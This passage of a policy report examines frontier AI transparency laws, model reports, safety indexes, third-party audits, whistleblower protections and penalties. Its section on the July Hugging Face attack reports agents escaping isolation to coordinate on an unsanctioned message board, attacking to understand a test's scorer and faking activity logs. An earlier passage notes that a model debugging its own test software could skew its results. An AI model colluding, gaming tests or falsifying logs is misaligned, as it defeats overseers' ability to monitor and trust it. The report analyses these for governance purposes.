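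The claims that matter most for catastrophic risk are harder to check. Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher rested partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought it could do so within three months. Outsiders can't repeat that survey. Anthropic also disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software for testing it, and that a misaligned model could in principle have exploited this to influence its own results. Readers can't tell whether the model did so. The details of biology tests are mostly unavailable for a better reason: they could help someone make a weapon.

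Some of the argument is also in other documents. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model showed no new worrying properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 had made a similar comparison in May. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but a mistake about the first model would carry over to each model compared with it.

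A single report may also describe two different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders can try to get around those safeguards and publish what they find, but they can't test Mythos without access to it.

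### When disclosure changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares policies that make organisations publish facts in order to change their conduct. It finds that such a policy works in steps. An organisation discloses information, people notice and understand it, and they choose differently as a result. The organisation then notices those choices and responds by improving what the policy targets. If any step fails, the organisation may publish a great deal without changing its behaviour.

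Information has the most effect when it fits people's habits, reaching them as they make a decision and in a form they can easily use. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 were hard to act on because people learned from them that the danger had risen, but not where it was or what to do about it.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are the best-known success of public disclosure. In January 1998, the county began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade based on its inspection score, with an A for 90 or more points out of 100. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card and others made this optional, and the cities adopted their rules at different times. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used these differences to estimate the cards' effects.

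Inspection scores rose by about 5% where display was mandatory. Customers also responded. According to sales tax records, revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and by less than 1% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had reduced these admissions by 20%. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers moving to better restaurants could not explain the whole improvement.

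Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the last of these findings with more data and found no evidence that grading had improved public health. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had no new grades, they found similar declines.

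Their criticism is about illness, so customers may still have responded to the grades. But higher inspection scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie noticed that many scores were just above the cutoff for an A, which suggests that inspectors sometimes rounded up. AI developers have more opportunity to inflate their results, because they choose the tests, run them and decide what counts as passing.

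### Who could respond to a model report

The chain is much weaker for frontier AI, even if one accepts the original findings about restaurants.

| Link | Hygiene grades | Model reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People see the information when they decide | A card in the window | A long document on the developer's website |
| They understand it | An A is better than a B | Developers use different tests, and experts disagree about the results |
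| They choose differently | They eat somewhere else | Customers can switch models, but other people bear most of the catastrophic risk |
| The organisation notices | Its takings fall | It can rarely tell whether a customer left over safety |
| It improves the right thing | It cleans the kitchen, or charms the inspector | It improves its safeguards, or the way it tests and describes them |

Choosing a cleaner restaurant protects the diner, but cancelling a subscription because the model might help a terrorist hardly reduces the customer's own risk, since the terrorist can still use the model. Most of the people an engineered disease would kill will never have paid the developer anything, so they can't respond by taking their money elsewhere.

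Factory pollution is a closer comparison, because the people who live near a plant are usually not its customers. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the US government first published companies' toxic releases in 1989, the companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later reduced their releases by more than others in their industries. Disclosure can therefore influence companies through their investors, and Anthropic now has public shareholders, as Google, Meta and Microsoft already did.

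But investors care about harm to others mainly when the company might have to pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million. Even perfectly informed investors would have reason to take only a twentieth of the risk into account.

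Specialist readers may be more useful than the general public. The Midas Project built its complaints against OpenAI by comparing the company's promises with its system cards, which few members of the public would do. Job applicants and large business customers can ask about safeguards before signing a contract. Legislators can cite a report when they propose a stricter law. These people are few, and none of them has to act. But a company with five or six serious competitors for staff has reason to care what a few hundred researchers think of it.

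### Scoring companies on visible evidence

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what the models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments.

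The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator where these showed that it had done what it promised. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

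The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had joined a year after the first signatories. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. The 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points across three indicators, and 11 of them earned none.

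A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company might protect its weights extremely well without saying so publicly. Some companies that scored zero mostly don't develop their own models, so the commitment hardly suited them. Readers who treat the 17% as a measure of security will probably think practice is worse than it is.

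Some of the high scores are misleading too. Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated sound and images, averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no sound or image models got the points automatically. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

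The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions. With an average score near 50%, they would have agreed about half the time if they had assigned the same number of points at random. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For instance, it isn't clear what a company has to do to "empower" its trust and safety team.

Wang and colleagues therefore mainly criticize the commitments themselves, which assigned nobody to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest that companies report their progress, perhaps after six months. Their method also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did, because a company gets the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway.

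### Two indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the data, labour and computing that went into a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the third edition in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models.

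The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline, because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added low-scoring companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But some companies in both editions did fall sharply, including Meta, from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral, from 55 to 18.

The rise in 2024 showed that an index can change what companies publish. The researchers asked developers to submit information, and each disclosed new details on about 17 indicators on average. Developers wanted better scores and could get them by publishing more, which takes much less work than making a model safer.

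The nonprofit research group EleutherAI argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that the index's first edition mixed transparency with other qualities and suited companies selling a product better than groups that release their models openly for research. The objection has some merit, because adding up 100 indicators gives a fact about training data the same weight as a fact about catastrophic risk. A person worried about biological weapons would learn more from the few relevant indicators than from the total.

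The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to judge safety itself, relying on expert opinion. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes the July 2026 edition, in which seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. The six categories were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

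Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. It had received a C in the first edition in December 2024 and a C+ in both editions since, so the best grade has barely changed while models have become far more capable. No company received an A in any category. Mistral came last in its first appearance, and xAI fell three places to seventh.

Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach, which is to release models that anyone can download and modify. A company that does this can't withdraw a model or monitor its users, so it will score badly on any measure that rewards such controls. A low score may fairly reflect the risk if the model is dangerous, but not if it is well behind the frontier. According to the institute, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so some of their low grades may reflect missing information.

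The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, which most of the companies it grades are trying to build. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a reader who thinks the existential danger is small should give less weight to the grades for existential safety, where the report found the whole industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

The Safety Index is easier to use than a 200-page system card, much like a restaurant hygiene grade. Unlike health inspectors, though, its graders can't inspect the companies' internal operations.

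### Late reports

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying subscribers without publishing a model report. It described the release as experimental and said it would publish one when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that it contained too little about safety to be of much use.

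In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its public commitments. Nobody fined Google or ordered it to do anything, and it isn't clear that the company lost any customers.

Later that year, xAI was slower. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model report and published one on 20 August, six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic called reckless. Five days after the launch, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three of its competitors. The department had presumably chosen the companies before the launch, but it still made the announcement while the report was missing.

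Criticism may have sped up both reports, although Google had already said it would publish one. People had been using the models for weeks by the time the reports appeared, so outsiders could not have used the reports to argue for delaying the release.

SB 53 took effect in 2026 and would have made the Grok 4 case simple, assuming the model and its developer met the law's thresholds. Google could have argued that its experimental release didn't count, because the statute excludes releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That argument seems weak for a product Google included in a paid subscription. But a developer that wants more time before publishing has a reason to call its next release a preview.

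### Trade secrets and training data

Secrecy about security is partly justified, but Wang and colleagues think companies could reveal more about how they protect their model weights without much danger, because at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators.

The main legal objections to compelled disclosure rest on trade secrets and free speech. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is raising both in a court challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

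xAI sued three days before the law took effect in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he found xAI's trade secret claims too general because the company had not shown what was distinctive about its own datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing.

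A better-prepared version of the claim might succeed. The Institute for Law & AI explains that whether forced disclosure takes property depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 applies to models released before the legislature passed it, which helps xAI. The same claim against SB 53 would be much weaker, because it mostly covers future models and lets developers redact their trade secrets.

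The judge also found the vagueness claim weak, reasoning that the list of topics made up for any lack of clarity in the phrase "high-level summary". The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. SB 53 also requires "summaries" and lists what they must cover.

### Can a state make a developer describe its risks?

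The free-speech claim matters most for safety laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A spokesman for ARI, which supports California in the case, thought xAI would probably lose but that a win would have serious consequences.

Much depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive because the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Courts apply *intermediate scrutiny* to most rules about commercial speech, and it requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. California wants a more lenient test, as does Columbia University's Knight Institute, which argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)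 that such a test should apply to accurate information about products.

Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because the summaries help consumers choose between products. He thought it implausible that no consumer could use them. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, for instance by showing that the summaries are of little practical use to consumers.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. That court had already drawn a line in 2024, in a case about social media. It held that reports on how a platform moderates controversial content were not commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied, as Midpage summarises the decision. On 9 November 2026 it drew another, in a case about climate disclosure that Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes. California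 could make companies report the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It probably could not make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of how climate change might affect their business, because those assessments required predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. A model's release date, supported languages and past test results are facts about the developer's own product, much like a company's figures for its own emissions. An assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction, and people disagree politically about how dangerous AI is. California could reply that this prediction concerns a product the developer is selling, whereas the climate law asked companies about outside events. The difference is real, and the main developers were publishing such assessments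 before any law required them. But a developer that wanted to challenge SB 53 would probably start with the requirement to disclose these assessments.

The climate ruling also makes the research on disclosure more important. Morrison Foerster reports that California's aim of reducing emissions did not justify requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, partly because the state had offered no evidence that such reporting reduces emissions. If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53's risk assessments, California would need evidence that publishing them makes models safer, and the restaurant and pollution studies would be a weak substitute.

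The court added that California could have regulated emissions directly, which would restrict speech less than making companies publish assessments. By the same reasoning, a state might find it easier to defend a law that requires a working filter against this kind of challenge than one that requires companies to describe the dangers of not having a filter, even if lawmakers chose disclosure because it seemed more modest.

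The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited the court's recent decisions on climate and drug-price disclosure, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force during the appeal. If xAI loses, it can still try to prove its case at trial, since the courts have so far considered only whether to block the law temporarily.

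## Independent checks on what developers say

Even if courts let states compel developers to publish risk assessments, readers would still depend on tests that the developers designed, ran and graded themselves. Outsiders with access to a company's records and models could check more than readers can. But people use "audit" for at least three different checks, and a developer that passes one may fail the others.

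Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its filter for dangerous biology requests every month, and reports that the filter blocks 95% of such requests. An outsider could check *compliance* (whether the developer ran the tests), *accuracy* (whether the filter really blocks 95%), or *adequacy* (whether 95% is good enough).

Reviewers can use records to check fairly quickly whether a developer followed its framework. Checking whether its reported figures are accurate takes access to the model and people who are good at getting around filters. Whether the safeguards are adequate depends on how much risk is acceptable, and a low failure rate can mislead. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could follow its framework and report an accurate failure rate even if its filter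 barely slowed a patient attacker.

| Arrangement | Compliance | Accuracy | Adequacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois's annual audit, from 2028 | Yes | Partly | No |
| California's designated verifiers (SB 813) | Only if a developer hires one to check it | Only if a developer hires one to check it | Only if a developer hires one to check it |
| California's auditor registry (AB 1405) | Sets rules for audits but requires none | No | No |
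| Outside evaluators under the EU code | No | Yes, for the risks they test | No |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | No | Yes, mainly by examining the argument | Partly |
| Yearly procedural review at Anthropic | Yes, for the main procedures | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |

### Illinois's annual audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to determine whether it has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and public reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from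 transparency to verification. The act copies most of its other duties from California and New York.

That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a company with a vague framework will have an easy audit. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor covering all of it should check some of the developer's claims about its models as well as its paperwork. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could probably give a clean report to a developer that had kept an incident from the state.

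The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But no official has to approve the choice, and the developer can hire a different firm the next year if it disliked the report.

Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict them to reading sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The act mentions access to materials but not to models, so an auditor can ask for test results but has no clear right to rerun the tests.

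Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials request the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version, though the attorney general might obtain the full text through an investigation.

A bad audit finding has no automatic consequence. The auditor must explain any material departure from the requirements and recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer violated its framework, and the auditor's report would help prove the violation.

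It isn't clear who will do the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. Lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. According to The X Radio, other late amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information, after Anthropic, the emergency agency and others raised concerns. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

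SB 315 closes one possible loophole in its audit requirement. Developers may be able to comply with a federal law instead of the state law, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, used a similar arrangement for pollution. It required many plants to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

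In a study of 473 plants, researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. Under these rules, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that they had already known how to measure pollution.

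Emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, a modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

Suppose an auditing firm earns a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer and expects four more years of work. A critical report that loses the client would cost the firm $2 million. If a falsely favourable report has only a one in ten chance of being discovered, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the firm more than $20 million. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't change this, because the firm's reward for leniency is next year's contract. Assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee removes most of that reward.

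The Gujarat experiment is only a partial guide to auditing AI developers. It changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Gujarat also had numerical limits on pollution, and an engineer could check a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney. A second auditor could similarly check whether an AI developer had run a test, but not whether its framework was adequate, because nobody has set a limit to measure it against. Gujarat's regulator could also shut plants down, which gave them a reason to respond to honest reports.

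The industry's small size is another problem. With six developers and perhaps three firms able to audit them, random assignment would often give a developer an auditor that had just seen a close rival's secrets. Confidentiality rules could help, but the developer would still have reason to object.

Even so, the experiment is a good reason to distrust the way Illinois selects auditors. The state already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act, so it could collect audit fees in the same way and choose the auditors from an approved list. It could also pay a second team to repeat part of each audit. That may be the easiest part of the experiment to copy, because it would work even if developers still chose their own auditors.

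### California vets auditors but doesn't require audits

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire one, though CIO Dive describes the two laws as a framework for independent evaluation.

Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being assessed may pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law gives auditors no right of access, so they will see only what their clients agree to show them. Auditors must report every year on their methods and funding, but don't have to disclose what they found.

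The law gives developers one reason to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can take into account that an audit met a recognised standard, although this doesn't decide the case. However, an unfavourable report could help the person suing.

Under an earlier version of the bill, a state commission would have published both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The more demanding standards could have given auditors a basis for judging adequacy. The final law has no commission, and Senator McNerney's office calls what remains a "voluntary flexible framework".

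From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public registry before they sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. Their reports must list anything they failed to assess and any gaps in their access. This requirement is sensible because an auditor who saw very little could otherwise produce a report that looks thorough.

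But the auditor gives this report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. A bad finding also has no consequence for the company under AB 1405, though the state can remove an auditor from the registry for misconduct.

Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier draft banned auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends.

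### Evaluators under the European code

A developer that signs the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agrees to have qualified outsiders test its models for systemic risk, in addition to testing them itself. It can do without outside evaluators only if its model is similarly safe to one that has already complied, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one.

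Both exceptions are understandable, since qualified evaluators are scarce and repeating every test on a nearly identical model would waste their time. But *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a reference article, notes that models are judged similarly safe partly on the basis of comparable benchmark results. Two models can score about the same even if one is much easier to misuse. A developer also has less reason to search hard for an evaluator if failing to find one excuses it from the test.

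The developer chooses the evaluators and would normally pay them. It must attach any available evaluator reports to the model report it sends to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. A bad result doesn't block a release by itself, but the developer must consider it when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can then challenge that decision.

Evaluators need adequate access, but the code doesn't specify very precisely what that means. In practice they usually get little time and limited access to the model and technical information, which restricts what they can conclude. If an evaluator has time for only 100 independent attempts to get around a filter, and the true success rate is 3%, all of them will fail about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 0.3% with the same confidence would take about 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can examine only the finished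 product may also miss a weakness that would be obvious from the technical details.

### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Anthropic promises to "work toward" regular external review of its Risk Reports, but its policy requires a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and its redactions prevent readers of the public version from judging whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's board, its chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are this serious. The Trust can also request a review of any report, although that review may be private.

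If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, as its stock market filing reportedly stated, whether it must undergo a review now depends on what it redacts. The company can avoid a compulsory review by publishing enough for outsiders to judge the risk themselves, which would also be a good outcome. This arrangement is weak because people inside the company, or close to it, decide whether a report discloses enough.

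Anthropic selects the reviewers with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must have expertise in dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company, and their livelihoods shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. The policy doesn't specify who pays them. Requiring the Trust's approval improves on Illinois's rule because management can't appoint reviewers alone, but management still proposes the candidates.

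Reviewers receive the whole report, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the reasoning and redactions, identify claims they disagree with, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic expects to answer some follow-up questions, but the policy doesn't promise access to the models or the underlying data, so reviewers can detect flawed reasoning more easily than false measurements.

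The reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, and Anthropic asks them to do so within 30 days. They can't veto a decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the responsible officer normally make that decision, and may make it before the review is finished. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

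In October 2025 and March 2026, the outside reviewer METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR also recommended changes to the safety experiments for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly released models, and published OpenAI's response. Outside reviewers may depend on a developer even if they take no money from it, because a developer that dislikes a review can refuse to take part in the next one.

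About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures. This review would reveal a late Risk Report, but by design it doesn't assess whether the report's conclusion is right.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators among their staff, with access like an employee's. These evaluators could check compliance, accuracy and adequacy. They might see a team drop an inconvenient test before anyone reports on it, or learn how the company uses an unreleased model. An annual auditor would probably arrive too late to see either.

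No law requires the arrangement, so each company can decide whom to admit, who pays them, what they may publish and when they have to leave. Those terms matter more than the access itself, because an evaluator who sees everything but needs permission to publish is closer to a consultant than an auditor. A bad finding has no legal consequence unless it also reveals a breach of some other duty.

Working beside a company's staff every day can also make evaluators more sympathetic to them, as it can with bank supervisors. Rotating evaluators would help, and so would having an outside body appoint them and set their pay. External auditing under the White House accord is also voluntary, so it raises the same questions about appointment and publication.

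### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face shows what investigators can learn after an incident. About six weeks later, on 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports alongside OpenAI's own, according to Fortune.

METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) reconstructed much of what happened. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without OpenAI's cooperation.

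The purpose of the attack was harder to establish. METR thought it seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents wrote and did, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what drives its behaviour. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, so some of the evidence was unreliable.

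Another obstacle is the volume of records, which cover billions of agent actions. A person reading one action per second without a break would need almost 32 years to read a billion of them. Investigators have to use software to select what they read, and they can't be sure what it missed.

These findings mostly help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's account of what its agents did is accurate, but whether OpenAI had complied with its own policies is now part of California's lawsuit. The attorney general also served a subpoena about five weeks after the reports appeared, so the reports evidently didn't contain everything the state wanted to know. A subpoena can compel a company to produce documents that an investigator relying on the company's cooperation can only request.

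### Employees who report problems

Auditors can miss a problem because they don't know what to ask for. Employees may already know which results a team left out of a report, or that nobody reads the logs. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees, so a fair number of people should be able to notice if the public version is misleading.

The new protections in California's SB 53 apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not silence or punish these employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or responsible colleague inside the company. Journalists are not on that list. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger"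 to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting problems anonymously. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a problem contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

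The protection for reporting danger matters because SB 53 permits a lot of dangerous conduct, probably including releasing a model with a weak filter. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

| What the person reports | Employee responsible for critical safety risks | Other employee | Independent contractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
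| The developer broke SB 53 | Protected | Protected under the general law if reported to a suitable authority | Probably not protected |
| Conduct is lawful but poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger | Protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The criticism seems largely right about eligibility. An engineer who trains models could see a serious danger before the safety team does, but may not count as "responsible" for managing it. Companies also often hire contractors to test their models, and these contractors can have the same access as employees without the same protection. An embedded evaluator would probably be in the same position.

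Safety staff gain real protection, and they are the people most likely to know that a developer has broken its framework, so calling the protection an "illusion" goes too far. But the wording lets companies dispute who counts as safety staff. An employee who isn't sure would need a lawyer's advice before speaking up, and some will say nothing.

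## Penalties and other consequences for breaking a commitment

Auditors and employees can show that a developer broke its framework, but only a few officials can penalise the developer. A whistleblower who sues under SB 53 over retaliation can get only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

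### Maximum penalties

The California row below follows the act's penalty section, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and the European row follows Article 101 of the AI Act. The other rows rely on summaries by the law firms Alston & Bird and Latham & Watkins and on the list of breaches in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. New York's daily charge comes from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

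| Law | Who can act | Against what breach | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, since January 2026 | California Attorney General | A large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework | $1 million per violation, depending on severity |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York Attorney General | Mainly missing reports and false statements | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for unfiled disclosures |
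| SB 315, from January 2027 | Illinois Attorney General | The same breaches as in California, plus failing to obtain the annual audit from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | European Commission | Intentional or negligent breach of the duties on general-purpose models; misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring an order | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |

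Earlier versions of the American legislation set higher maximum penalties. California's bill originally allowed $10 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce his state's new amounts, seems unsure about them. When the governor signed SB 315, Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

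The Commission can't fine a developer merely for breaking the voluntary code of practice, but it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine for breaching the act.

### Who can stop a release

None of the three state laws lets an official block a release because the model is dangerous, though New York can stop a large developer that hasn't filed its disclosure statement.

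The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its order would apply only to the European market, so it would not stop the company from using the model internally in California or selling it to Americans. A recall also achieves little if the company has published the weights, since people will keep their copies.

Under older laws, California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices the state is challenging. The White House has held models back without going to court.

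No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, and the caption of California's case against OpenAI doesn't cite the act. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and it does not appear to have imposed any following its information requests in August.

### When a penalty deters

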